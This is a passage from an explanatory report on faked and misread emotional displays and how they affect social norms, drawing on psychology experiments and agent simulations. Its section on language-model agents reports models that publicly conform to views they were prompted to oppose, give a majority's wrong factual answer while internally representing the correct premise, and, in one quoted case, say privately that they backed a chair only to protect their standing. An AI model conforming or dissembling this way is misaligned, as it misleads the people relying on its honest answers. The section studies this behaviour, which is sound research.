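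Recognising the emotion in a face is also easier than judging whether the person feels it. In *Who Can Catch a Liar?*, Ekman and O'Sullivan (1991) showed 509 people videos of ten women who all claimed to be enjoying a nature film. Half of the women were actually watching gruesome scenes. Secret Service agents judged correctly in 64% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The other groups, which included judges, psychiatrists and students, averaged between 53% and 58%.

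Bartlett, Littlewort and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Decoding of Facial Movements Reveals Deceptive Pain Expressions*, studied pain, which isn't one of the six emotions but is easier to produce on demand. They filmed people with an arm in ice water, and people faking pain with an arm in lukewarm water. Observers told real pain from faked pain no better than chance, and training raised their accuracy only to 55%. A computer program that tracked facial movements reached 85%. The most useful cue was the mouth, which fakers opened and closed too regularly.

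A face can therefore contain evidence of faking that people don't notice. The program's advantage might not last, because a faker who knew about the mouth's timing could vary it. People may also react to a fake without being able to identify it. In the car-sale experiment by Côté and colleagues, sellers distrusted the buyer who only acted angry, although nobody had asked them whether his anger was real.

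### What a recogniser learns from its labels

Software that recognises emotion from faces has to detect which muscles moved and then interpret the movement. Barrett and colleagues report that the best programs matched expert human coders on individual muscle movements about 90% of the time or more for well-lit, posed, front-facing images. In a 2017 contest on images from everyday life, accuracy fell below 83%. Computer vision has improved a lot since then, but detecting movements more accurately doesn't establish what they mean. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, note that developers of several recognition tools have assumed that faces match feelings.

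A recogniser learns by adjusting its outputs until they match the labels in its training data. If the labels come from onlookers, the best it can learn is

P(onlookers say "happy" | display),

which is a different quantity from

P(happy | display).

Suppose 100 customers smile at a cashier, but only 60 are happy and the rest are being polite. Onlookers label 95 of the faces "happy". A recogniser that reproduces their labels exactly scores 100% when tested against those labels, but it is wrong about at least 35 customers. More labels from the onlookers won't help, because they will repeat the same mistakes. The recogniser learns what this report calls perceived emotion, which is the right target for predicting how people will react to a face, but not for finding out what the person feels.

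Most datasets for emotion in text have the same limitation. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 of them, including its own. Crowdworkers, trained annotators or experts assigned the emotions in 13 of the 15.

### Language models and reported feelings

Shu and colleagues built their dataset, EXPRESS, from emotions that people reported themselves. They collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which the author had written something like "I feel scared" and replaced the emotion word with a blank. They then asked fourteen language models to fill in the blank using the rest of the post. The dataset has 251 different emotion words, and its posts average 259 words.

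Matching the exact word is a demanding test, since "thankful" and "grateful" count as different answers. Shu and colleagues therefore also converted each word into ten yes-or-no values, eight for basic emotions and two for positive and negative sentiment. "Angry" and "furious" have the same values, so they count as a match.

| GPT-4o's instructions | Exact word (%) | All ten values match (%) |
|---|---|---|
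| No examples | 31.3 | 38.8 |
| Four examples from similar posts | 36.4 | 43.6 |
| Think step by step | 31.0 | 38.3 |

GPT-4o did best of the 14 models on the ten values, but still got at least one wrong in most cases. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model designed to fill in blanks, guessed the exact word slightly more often without examples. The larger models overused words such as "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "frustrated", where people wrote "irritated", "restless" or "stressed". They also used milder words, such as "angry" for "furious" and "afraid" for "terrified".

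Language models score far higher on standard tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five such tests, which ask, for example, what a person in a short story is most likely to feel. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people in earlier studies. Both groups of researchers used models from roughly the same period, all old by late-2026 standards, so newer models don't explain the better results.

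The difference lies mostly in what counts as a correct answer. A test of emotional intelligence offers a few options, with an answer key drawn from emotion theory or from experts. Its stories are about fictional characters, so the right answer is what someone in that position should feel, and the story contains what the reader needs to work it out. In EXPRESS, the right answer is the word that one particular person used about a messy situation, and that person may have left out the detail that explains it. A model can therefore be good at predicting what people typically feel and still misidentify what this person feels.

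A further check by Shu and colleagues supports this explanation. They showed three emotion experts 213 posts for which GPT-4o's emotion word differed from the writer's. The experts picked the better word without knowing which was the model's. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word in 97 cases and the writer's in 89. They tended to choose the model's word because it was more specific or fit definitions of emotions better, and the writer's because it suited the context. The experts rarely agreed unanimously, so GPT-4o's small lead means little. But if experts had supplied the labels, the model would have scored much better on these posts with no more information about the writers.

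EXPRESS doesn't measure felt emotion directly either. It compares the model's answer with the emotion word the poster used, but that word is itself a display, and people can misname or exaggerate their feelings on an anonymous forum. The model also has to answer without seeing the word, which is the plainest evidence in the post. The low scores therefore show how hard it is to recover a feeling from a post that doesn't name it. They don't mean that a model misunderstands someone who writes "I feel scared".

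### A robot that adapts to one face

If people show the same emotion differently, a recogniser might do better by learning one person's habits. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 66 students, who each negotiated twice with a small humanoid robot about a shared holiday. In one session, the robot estimated the student's emotions with a fixed, general model of faces. In the other, it used a system that began adapting to that student during a six-minute practice game and continued during the negotiation.

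Both systems rated a face on two scales, valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how activated the person is). The robot then used changes in these ratings to decide how hard to bargain:

| | General model | Personalised system |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated arousal | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Robot's utility from the deal | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Share of students' moves that were concessions (%) | 28.1 | 37.4 |
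| Agreement that the robot considered the student's emotions (1–5) | 3.09 | 3.44 |

The robot got slightly better deals with the personalised system, and the students' utility didn't change significantly. This doesn't show that the system read the students more accurately, because Keskin and colleagues had no independent measure of what the students felt. The personalised system learned from the general model's labels, so it could reorganise that model's classifications of a face but had no outside source to correct them.

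The better deals could instead come from stronger signals. The robot added the change in valence to the change in arousal and bargained harder if the total was zero or positive. If a student became angry, and valence fell by 0.3 while arousal rose by 0.5, the total would be +0.2 and the robot's emotional component would push it to bargain harder. A system that produces higher and more variable arousal estimates can therefore change the robot's bargaining whether or not those estimates are right. Keskin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate adaptation from a difference in scale. The students thought the personalised robot took more account of their feelings, but they couldn't see its estimates.

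### Reading a display together with the situation

An observer who knows that displays can mislead doesn't have to ignore them. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a display is genuine:

P(anger | display) = P(anger) × P(display | anger) / P(display).

Suppose that 20% of the customers in a queue are angry, that 90% of the angry customers scowl, and that 15% of the others feign anger by scowling. In a queue of 100 people, 18 of the 20 angry customers scowl, and so do 12 of the other 80. Of the 30 scowls, 18 are genuine, so a scowl reflects real anger 60% of the time.

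If Bob assumes that all 100 customers feel what their faces show, he is right about 86 of them: the 18 who scowl in anger and the 68 who are calm and look it. His overall accuracy would make him seem a good judge, even though he believes every scowl and four in ten are fake. Calm faces are much more reliable here, since only 2 of the 70 customers who don't scowl are angry.

The 90% in this example is high, since the meta-analyses suggest that angry people scowl only 35% of the time. At that rate, if 15% of people who aren't angry still scowl, a scowling person is angry just 37% of the time. The 15% is an assumption in both cases, because researchers have rarely measured how often people scowl without anger.

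The situation changes the starting probability. If Bob has just pushed in, most people behind him are probably angry before he looks at anyone's face. Keeping the 90% and the 15% fixed gives:

| Customers who feel anger in this situation (%) | Chance that a scowling customer is angry (%) | Chance that a customer without a scowl is angry (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 60 | 3 |
| 50 | 86 | 11 |
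| 80 | 96 | 32 |

Facial expressions are only weakly linked to feelings, so an observer can read emotions more accurately by also considering the situation. A scowl is probably fake or accidental in a peaceful queue but almost certainly genuine after a provocation.

Goals also matter because they change how often people feign emotions. If angry customers get served first, the share of calm customers who scowl might rise from 15% to 45%. With 20% of customers angry, only a third of scowls are then genuine. If calm customers scowl as often as angry ones, Bob learns nothing from a scowl, and his estimate that the customer is angry stays at 20%. In Andrade and Ho's experiment, the proposers who ignored reported anger behaved as if those reports were equally uninformative.

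### Where the starting probability comes from

To use Bayes' rule, Bob needs an estimate of how likely anger is before he sees a display. *Emotion Prediction as Computation over a Generative Theory of Mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) models how people make such estimates. Its example is a television game in which two players each secretly choose to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, they share the pot. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

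The model infers from a player's choice what the player probably expected and wanted, including money, fairness and a good reputation. It then compares these with the outcome to predict 20 emotions. For example, a player who split and lost everything to a thief has reason to feel envy or fury, and a thief who cares about fairness has reason to feel guilt. The model's predictions closely matched those of human observers, and a version in which players cared only about money made worse predictions.

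Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, studied what observers can infer from a person's emotional display. If a player smiles at an outcome, she probably wanted it, and if she also looks surprised, she probably didn't expect it. Observers could infer what a person wanted from her reaction to what happened. They were much better at inferring what she had believed if they also saw her reaction to the outcome she was expecting. A Bayesian model's predictions correlated with the observers' judgments at 0.95 or higher.

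Put together, the two approaches give an observer who doesn't take a display at face value:

P(felt | display, situation, goals) ∝ P(felt | situation, goals) × P(display | felt, situation, goals).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is the estimate from the situation, and the second accounts for hiding and faking. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes a related theory in which observers first infer how a person appraised an event and only then name the emotion. Observers can also infer more lasting traits with such reasoning. Keskin and colleagues mention a Bayesian method by Terada and others that uses the emotions a negotiator shows on receiving an offer to infer how much that negotiator cares about the other side's outcome.

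However, these models have the same limitation as the recognisers. Houlihan and colleagues compare their predictions with what observers expect players to feel, not with what the players felt, so a model can match human judgment almost perfectly and still make the same mistakes.

### Working out the display rules

Display rules are customs about which emotions people should show, and they change what a calm face means. Suppose the store tells its cashiers never to scowl, and as a result only 10% of angry cashiers and 1% of the others do. If 20% of cashiers are angry, one who isn't scowling still has a 19% chance of being angry, so Bob learns almost nothing from a calm face. Scowls are now rarer and somewhat more informative, since a scowling cashier has a 71% chance of being angry.

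If Bob doesn't know that the rule exists, he can infer it. Suppose he considers cashiers equally likely to follow the rule or to behave like customers. He then watches a shopper insult a cashier, which would make 80% of people angry, and the cashier's face stays calm. Without the rule, the chance of a calm face is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.25. With the rule, it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.99 ≈ 0.92, about 3.7 times as high. After three insulted cashiers have kept calm faces, Bob can be about 98% sure that the rule exists, provided that each cashier reacts independently. He can therefore learn little about how the cashiers feel from their calm faces.

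An observer can learn even more by seeing the same person with and without an audience. Wu and Schulz (2020), in *Understanding Social Display Rules*, showed children a character who reacted to an event with one expression in front of another person and a different one behind that person's back. Older children could work out from the two expressions what the other person had wanted. If Alice smiles at a football result beside a friend and frowns once he has left, the frown is better evidence of how she feels, and the smile suggests that his team won.

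An observer who reasons like this still makes mistakes. Bob can be right that a scowl has a 60% chance of being genuine and still misjudge whether Alice's is. He also needs realistic values for how often people hide and feign emotions, which he can learn only if he sometimes finds out what somebody really felt. A simulation can supply that information from its records, but people in a queue rarely get it.

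## What happens to norms when approval and anger are faked?

Bob learns the norm for the queue by comparing how people react when he waits and when he pushes in. A fake scowl from Alice misleads him about how she feels, and if enough customers fake their reactions, they can also mislead him about the norm.

### How much faking a norm can survive

A small illustrative model makes this comparison exact. Every observer shows a reaction of +1 when Bob waits his turn and −1 when he pushes in, and Bob takes every display at face value. The enforcement gap is the average reaction he perceives after complying minus the average he perceives after violating, here 1 − (−1) = 2. Pushing in gains him g on the same scale, and he complies if the gap is larger than g.

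Customers who want to push in have a reason to reverse their displays, smiling at queue-jumpers and scowling at people who wait. If a share r does this, the average reaction to compliance falls to (1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r, and the average reaction to a violation rises to −(1 − 2r). Other customers may hide their emotions to avoid a quarrel. If a share m does this, their reactions count as zero in both averages. If a share f scowls at everyone, the average reaction to a violation stays at −1, but the average reaction to compliance falls to 1 − 2f.

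| What some observers do | Enforcement gap | Share at which the norm fails if g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse their displays | 2(1 − 2r) | 25% |
| Show nothing | 2(1 − m) | 50% |
| Show anger at everyone | 2(1 − f) | 50% |

An observer who reverses their displays does twice as much damage to the norm as one who shows nothing, because Bob loses an honest reaction and gets a misleading one instead. An observer who shows anger at everyone does the same damage as one who shows nothing, because Bob waits only when people react differently to waiting and pushing in. The total amount of anger makes no difference. As the temptation, g, grows, fewer such observers are enough to break the norm. If g is 1.5, the norm fails once 12.5% of observers reverse their displays or 25% show nothing.

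Other people's faking doesn't change the guilt Bob feels about his own act. If he feels guilt worth c for pushing in, he complies as long as gap + c is larger than g. With g = 1 and c = 0.4, the norm holds until 35% of observers reverse their displays or 70% show nothing. Guilt protects the norm less in Noe because it partly depends on other agents' displays, but Noe's fixed payoffs for keeping and breaking the norm also help sustain it.

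### Liars who are asked about the norm

Savarimuthu, Arulanandam and Purvis (2011), in *Aspects of Active Norm Learning and the Effect of Lying*, simulated a related kind of dishonesty. A hundred agents have to settle on driving on the left or on the right. When two agents meet, each gains 1 point if they have chosen the same side and loses 1 if they haven't. Each agent drives on the side it values more and updates these values by a simple form of Q-learning:

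new value = 0.7 × old value + 0.3 × reward.

The agents can learn in three ways:

- By doing, an agent updates the side it chose with the reward it got.
- By observing, it watches another agent's encounter and updates with that agent's reward.
- By asking, it finds out which side another agent considers the norm, and updates that side with a reward of 1.

When everyone is honest, agents that use all three settle on a side fastest. Liars give false answers when others ask them about the norm. Suppose an agent values the left at 1 and the right at 0. Two lies in a row raise the value of the right to 0.3 and then to 0.51. If the agent then watches a driver on the left meet somebody on the right, the value of the left drops to 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.4. This is below 0.51, so the agent switches sides. Lies can build up because the value of the right falls only when somebody drives there and fails,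 which doesn't happen while everyone keeps left.

How many liars the society can tolerate depends heavily on how the researchers test it:

| Learning channels and test | Most liars if all agents must agree | Most liars if 80% must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Observing and asking: agreement at step 200 | 25 | 29 |
| Observing and asking: agreement that lasts | 2 | 11 |
| All three: agreement that lasts | 2 | 2 |

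The table gives the largest number of liars at which every run passed the test. Above that number, success at step 200 drops quickly, and with 46 liars the agents never all agree.

Savarimuthu and colleagues found by accident that reaching agreement is very different from keeping it. They had expected a society with 22 liars to stay in agreement because it had agreed by step 200. It still agreed at step 300, but not from step 400 to 600. It agreed again at step 700 and then lost agreement once more, so a researcher who stopped at step 200 would have reported a stable norm. Their explanation is that agents first converge by watching each other, then liars talk some of them into switching, and these agents switch back when they find that the side they joined earns less.

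Savarimuthu and colleagues had also expected agents to resist lies better if they could learn from their own encounters. Instead, 80% agreement could survive only 2 liars, down from 11. The researchers say that agents with all three channels settle on a side faster but also abandon it faster, so disturbances started by liars spread through the society twice as quickly.

These agents lie about the norm, not about their feelings, but some of the result also applies to faked emotions. A novice at the taxi rank can ask a driver about the custom or watch the driver's face, and the driver can fake both the answer and the expression. In either case a norm can take hold and later break down, so anyone running a simulation with faked emotions should check for agreement throughout the run.

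The simulation's numbers can't be applied to faked displays. Its 25 liars match the 25% of reversed displays in the enforcement-gap example only by coincidence, because the 25% depends on the choice of g. Driving on the same side also benefits everybody, and no agent in the simulation punishes another for driving on the wrong side. Misinformed drivers soon lose points, but if customers smile when Bob pushes in, he reaches the door sooner and gets no sign that their smiles were fake. Faked displays might therefore do more harm to a queueing norm than lies do to a driving convention.

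### Agents that enforce a norm they dislike

Faking can also keep a norm going. Suppose only 10% of the customers mind queue-jumping. If the others honestly show nothing, the enforcement gap is 0.2, and Bob pushes in whenever he gains more than that by doing so. If the others copy the reactions of the 10%, the gap is 2, and he can't tell this queue from one where everybody cares.

*The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) explains how a whole population might come to practice what the paper calls false enforcement, in which an agent pressures others to follow a norm that it privately opposes. The title refers to Hans Christian Andersen's story of an emperor who parades in clothes that don't exist, while his subjects, afraid of looking stupid, praise them.

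The model has 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few are true believers, who always follow the norm. The rest are disbelievers, who oppose it with a conviction S that varies evenly between 0 and 0.38. Agents can pressure their neighbours to comply or to deviate. The net pressure on an agent is the number of neighbours enforcing the norm minus the number enforcing deviance, divided by the total number of neighbours. A disbeliever then

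- complies if net pressure > S;
- also enforces the norm if net pressure > S + K.

K is the cost of enforcing, which Centola and colleagues set at 0.125, the pressure that one neighbour in eight exerts. From these rules it follows how many disbelievers give in:

| Enforcers of the norm minus enforcers of deviance, out of eight neighbours | Disbelievers who comply (%) | Disbelievers who also enforce (%) |
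|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 0 |
| 2 | 66 | 33 |
| 3 | 99 | 66 |
| 4 | 100 | 99 |

By contrast, agents enforce what they really believe if their conviction, multiplied by the share of neighbours acting against that belief, exceeds K. A true believer, whose conviction is 1, therefore enforces the norm only while at least two of its eight neighbours deviate. True enforcement declines as more agents comply, while false enforcement grows because each agent that gives in adds to the pressure on the next.

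At the start, everybody acts on their private belief and nobody enforces the norm. If five true believers stand together on the grid, a cascade is almost certain. A disbeliever with three of them among its eight neighbours faces a pressure of 3/8 = 0.375, which is enough to make two thirds of disbelievers enforce the norm. These new enforcers put pressure on their own neighbours, who then do the same. Eventually the believers see no deviance around them and stop enforcing, and the disbelievers keep the norm going without them. Adding an equal number of opponents who never give in didn't stop these cascades. In a version where agents sometimes comply or enforce at random, cascades could start even without any believers.

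If the five believers are scattered, none of their neighbours faces enough pressure to start enforcing, and the norm doesn't spread. It also fails to spread if every agent can see every other, because five enforcers out of 1,000 create a pressure of only 0.005. Believers then have to make up about a third of the population to start a cascade. Too many believers can also prevent one. When scattered believers make up most of the population, they see mostly compliance, so they don't enforce the norm and they leave pockets of disbelievers alone.

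Links between distant parts of the grid also stop false enforcement, even though such links usually help news and diseases spread. When Centola and colleagues replaced more than 1% of local ties with random ones, cascades became smaller and rarer, and above 10% they disappeared. On the regular grid, an agent just outside a group of enforcers can have three neighbours inside it. After rewiring, it may have only one, which isn't enough to make it enforce.

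Centola and colleagues interpret all this as a sampling problem. An unpopular norm spreads where agents see a small, unrepresentative part of the population and assume the rest is like it. But they also mention a study of five vegetarian housing cooperatives in which local ties had the opposite effect. Residents overestimated each other's support for the dietary rules, but close friends were more likely to admit to each other that they broke them. The simulated agents can't confide in anyone. A close-knit group may sustain a false norm or expose it, depending on whether its members are ever honest in private.

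A simulation that assumes honest displays of emotion can't produce a norm like this one. Its disbelievers would show their neighbours that they don't mind deviance, and only the few believers would show anger. If everyone showed anger, it would mean that everyone supported the norm. In the model by Centola and colleagues, a population that almost unanimously wants the norm gone can produce the same amount of enforcement.

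### Why people criticise a dissenter they agree with

It is harder to explain why Bob would scowl at others for breaking a custom he dislikes than why he would follow it himself. Centola and colleagues suggest that compliance alone looks suspicious. True believers despise people who comply only to fit in, so those people try to seem sincere, and criticising someone who breaks the custom is an easy way to do it.

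In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) tested this idea with a fake wine tasting. Each of 52 students sat at a computer and tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine, labeled A, B and C. All three came from the same bottle, but the researchers had added vinegar to C. Before giving their own ratings, students saw those of four other tasters, all simulated, who praised A and ranked B below even C. A fifth simulated taster then rated A and B equally.

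About half the students went along with the group and rated B below A. Everyone then graded the other tasters' ability, either publicly or anonymously. Students who had conformed graded the dissenter lower than they graded the majority in public, but higher when grading anonymously. Those who hadn't conformed graded the dissenter higher in both cases. If the conformists had come to believe that B was worse, they should have graded the dissenter lower anonymously too.

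In a second experiment, 76 students rated a deliberately meaningless text attributed to a famous Harvard professor. On a scale from 0 to 4, students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56, while those who rated it publicly, after four simulated readers had praised it, gave it 2.73. Conformists again favoured other conformists over the lone critic in public. In private they graded them about equally, whereas the wine tasters had secretly preferred the critic.

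Both experiments compare people who chose to conform with people who chose not to, and the two groups may have differed from the start. But Willer and colleagues randomly assigned who graded in public, so the difference between public and private grades is good evidence that an audience changed the grades. The researchers never asked the students directly what they believed, because they worried that students would feel obliged to act consistently with their answers.

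False enforcement also had limits in the laboratory. In a pilot with 18 students, the simulated tasters praised the vinegary wine instead, and the students ignored them. Willer and colleagues conclude that people may need to be somewhat unsure of their own judgment before mild pressure can make them enforce a false one. The students also lost nothing by enforcing, and they were strangers with little reason to care about each other's approval. Having something to lose would probably have reduced false enforcement, while closer ties might have increased it.

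A third experiment tested whether enforcing a norm makes someone look sincere. In it, 45 students read the meaningless text and learned that somebody had praised it in public. Half learned that this person had then graded a fellow admirer 8 out of 10 and a critic 3, and the other half learned that the person had given both a 5. The first group was less suspicious that the person was pretending, and guessed that the person would privately rate the text 7.7 out of 10, compared with 6.3 in the second group. The unequal grades combined a high grade for the admirer with a low one for the critic, so either could have made the person seem sincere.

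In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan doubt that audiences are usually so trusting. They cite cases in which people readily suspect that someone enforces a norm to hide their own deviance, and they test experimentally when such suspicion arises. If observers grow suspicious whenever there is an obvious reason to fake, false enforcement may best protect those who use it where few people expect it. The enforcement-gap model leaves out this suspicion because Bob believes whatever he sees.

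### How unpopular norms collapse

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for when people, under social pressure, publicly express a preference they don't privately hold. According to Centola and colleagues, his *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) describes how people in the Soviet Union pretended to support the regime partly because they feared denunciation by neighbours who were pretending too. He also argues that such support can vanish suddenly, because once a few people say what they think, others find it easier to do the same, which encourages still others.

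The collapse is hard to predict because a small change in one agent's willingness to speak can cause it. Suppose ten agents privately dislike a norm. The first two will each say so once one other agent has. The third needs to hear two others first, the fourth needs to hear three, and so on up to the tenth, which needs to hear nine. Nobody goes first, so the norm seems to have unanimous support. Now suppose one of the first two becomes slightly bolder and speaks up unprompted. The other follows, then the third, and so on until all ten have spoken. Public support has dropped from 100% to zero, although nobody's opinion of the norm has changed.

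How easily a norm collapses depends on whether people would actually punish dissent. Centola and colleagues distinguish norms that people falsely enforce from those they only expect others to enforce. If nobody would punish dissent, one person who speaks up can end the norm, like the child in Andersen's story who laughs at the naked emperor. If people do punish it, the child gets scolded and everyone else learns to keep quiet, because fake anger deters them as much as honest anger does.

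False enforcement can also end because people start to believe in the norm. In one version of their model, Centola and colleagues let disbelievers gradually adopt the view they had been enforcing. By time step 80, almost everyone was enforcing the norm. The disbelievers with the weakest convictions converted first, and they stopped enforcing because they no longer needed to prove their sincerity. This reduced the pressure on the others to comply, and around step 560 the norm collapsed. By step 600, two thirds of the population refused to comply, even though the norm had more sincere supporters than at the start.

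### Language-model agents that go along with the group

Language-model agents also go along with norms they have been told to oppose. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) put 20 agents at a time into group discussions about 100 policies, such as a return to the office or a ban on petrol leaf blowers. YS prompted 16 of the agents with reasons to oppose the policy privately and the other four with reasons to support it. YS also told the opponents that most people seemed to be in favour, and that their goal was to share their thoughts while fitting in. After two rounds of discussion, a dissenter admitted to serious concerns and asked whether anyone else felt the same.

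| Model | Opponents who went along (%) | Same, without the two prompts about the group (%) | Discussions in which open opposition then spread (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64 | 53 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79 | 89 | 15 |
| Qwen3 235B | 82 | 69 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 66 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 70 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92 | 84 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92 | 52 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 94 | 92 | 0 |

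The third column leaves out both the statement about other people's views and the instruction to fit in. YS concludes from it that conformity emerges from the discussion itself. But the prompt template still labels the agent's opinion "your private belief", which might lead a model to keep it private.

The measure of conformity is also generous, because a program counted supportive and critical keywords and classified any statement that came out neutral as conforming. An agent that is evasive about the issue is hiding its view, which in the enforcement-gap model does half as much damage as stating the opposite view. However, a check against human judgments suggested that the keyword count underestimated conformity by about 12 percentage points.

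The study counted opposition as having spread if it rose by more than 30 percentage points after the dissenter spoke. Seven of the eight models rarely reached this threshold, so YS warns that simulations with language models may make norms look more stable than they are among people. When the dissenter claimed that several people had privately agreed with it, opposition spread in 64% of GPT-4o's discussions and 47% of Llama's. When it instead cited an anonymous poll in which 80% were opposed, opposition spread in only 25% and 36%, although the poll was accurate and much stronger evidence. Nothing the dissenter said made opposition spread in Kimi-K2.7's discussions.

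The agents also misjudged the group. After the discussion, YS privately asked agents of three models what share of members opposed the policy. The true figure was 80%, but the average guess was 66% for GPT-4o-mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7. Like the disbelievers on the grid, they had inferred support from public behaviour that didn't reflect it.

This study can't show whether a model that gives in still keeps a view of its own, because the prompt supplied the private views. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for such a view inside the model. They asked four small and mid-sized models for facts such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. After a model answered correctly, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. It gave in between 8% and 90% of the time, depending on the model.

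To answer correctly, the model has to work out an intermediate step that nobody mentions, in this case Spain. Ni and Zou used a method that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is poised to produce. When Qwen3.5-4B gave the majority's answer, the original intermediate step was among its top 100 word fragments 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated control. The difference was 22 and 24 points in two other models and only 3 in Llama. When the researchers hid each model's own earlier answer, the difference was between 25 and 43 points in all four, so the models weren't just rereading their earlier answers. With its earlier answer hidden, Qwen3.5-4B also gave in to the majority 89% of the time instead of 8%.

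Ni and Zou call such agents silent dissenters, but say that what remains is a premise, not a belief. A model can work out "Spain" from the question alone without believing that the majority is wrong. The agents that gave in also represented the country behind the majority's answer, so their internal activity doesn't show which answer they believed.

Some agents, when asked off the record, say they conformed for strategic reasons. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), an agent that had supported a committee's chair in a debate wrote, "I only backed the Chair publicly to protect our standing". *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto et al., 2026) distinguishes this kind of conformity, which aims at acceptance, from conformity based on the belief that the majority is better informed. The two look the same from outside, but the models' internal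 activity suggests that different mechanisms may drive them. The paper also finds that small changes to the social setting may change whom a model tries to please, which a few malicious users could exploit.

The experiments by YS and by Ni and Zou are about false compliance. Their agents had no way to punish a dissenter, so we still don't know whether a language model would publicly criticise another agent for a view it privately shares. Researchers could test this by letting agents grade each other in public and in private, as the wine tasters did.

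Agents can behave identically whether they support a norm or only pretend to, so researchers need other evidence to tell the two apart. *Behavior is Not Enough* describes a simulation in which agents play a game about contributing to a common fund. Each round, the program privately asks every agent what it expects others to do and what it thinks others expect of it. On the grid of disbelievers, privately asking agents about their own views would expose false enforcement immediately, because the program stores each agent's belief. A language model's private answer, however, is another display that could be faked, just like its public behaviour.

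## What happens to norms when emotions are misread?

Even if every customer in the queue is honest, Bob can fail to learn the norm because he misreads them. For example, they might all smile when he waits and scowl when he pushes in, but he sometimes mistakes one expression for the other.

### How misreading narrows the gap

In the enforcement-gap model, approval counts as +1 and anger as −1, and Bob follows the norm if the gap is larger than his gain from pushing in. Let a be the probability that he reads approval as anger, and b the probability that he reads anger as approval. When he waits, he perceives (1 − a) − a = 1 − 2a on average. When he pushes in, he perceives −(1 − b) + b = −(1 − 2b). The gap is therefore

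(1 − 2a) + (1 − 2b) = 2(1 − a − b).

Only the sum of the two error rates, a + b, matters. If Bob sees anger in every face, a is 1 and b is 0, so the gap is zero and he learns nothing about the norm. The same happens if he sees approval in every face. If a + b is greater than 1, he learns the opposite of the norm.

If a share r of customers also reverse their displays, the gap becomes

2(1 − 2r)(1 − a − b).

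| Reversed displays (r) | Approval read as anger (a) | Anger read as approval (b) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.96 |

If pushing in gains Bob 1 point, the norm survives in the fourth row and fails in the fifth, even though he misreads only one more smile in ten. Faking alone reduces the gap by 0.4 and misreading alone reduces it by 0.6, but together they reduce it by 0.88 rather than 1, because Bob sometimes misreads a fake scowl as a smile, which is what an honest customer would have shown him.

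Bob is more likely to mistake a scowl for tiredness, which counts as zero, than to make the larger error of taking it for a smile. If he misses a share m of all reactions in this way, the gap is 2(1 − m), the same as if the customers he misread had hidden their emotions.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Bob may also recognise an emotion but misjudge its strength. If his errors are independent and average zero, they slow his learning but don't change what he eventually learns. When his typical error is σ, the typical error in his average after n reactions is σ/√n. With σ = 2, he learns very little from one reaction, but after 100 reactions his average is typically off by only 0.2.

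A systematic bias remains however many reactions he sees. Its effect on the norm depends on which reactions it distorts:

- If Bob reads every reaction as 0.6 points angrier than it is, he perceives 0.4 after waiting and −1.6 after pushing in. The gap is still 2, so he learns the norm but thinks the customers are bad-tempered.
- If he underestimates only approval by 0.6, the gap falls to 1.4 and stays there.
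- If he overestimates only anger by 0.6, the gap grows to 2.6, and he follows the norm more readily than the customers' reactions warrant.

Confusing smiles with scowls biases Bob's estimate, even if each mistake is random. He can misread a smile only as something worse and a scowl only as something better, so the mistakes don't cancel out. In the fourth row of the table, a thousand reactions would give him a very precise estimate of 1.12, but the gap the customers displayed was 1.6. If he knows his error rates, a and b, he can recover that gap by dividing his estimate by 1 − a − b = 0.7.

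Averaging also works only if Bob keeps getting reactions. If an early misreading convinces him that people here hate small talk, he stops making it and never finds out that they don't mind. A mistake that makes him avoid something can therefore last longer than one that makes him try it.

### Punishment that never dies down

Anagnou, Polani and Salge, in *The Effect of Noise on the Emergence of Continuous Norms*, simulated how random errors affect a norm about sharing food. Each run starts with 100 agents that have three inherited traits: how much they eat in one turn, how much they let others eat before punishing them, and how harshly they punish. An agent eats, checks how much the ten agents before it ate, and punishes any that ate more than it allows. The punisher loses a tenth as much energy as the agent it punishes. Agents that run out of energy die, and those with plenty reproduce.

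In one version, agents act exactly on their traits, while in the other, the program adds a random error every time an agent uses a trait. The typical size of each error is also inherited, so evolution could in principle remove the errors.

Without noise, the agents punished each other heavily at first because they started with different standards. They settled on shared standards after about 200 rounds, punishment declined, and populations grew into the thousands. With noise, most populations stayed at around 20 agents, although food was plentiful. Their members ate more per turn and kept punishing each other.

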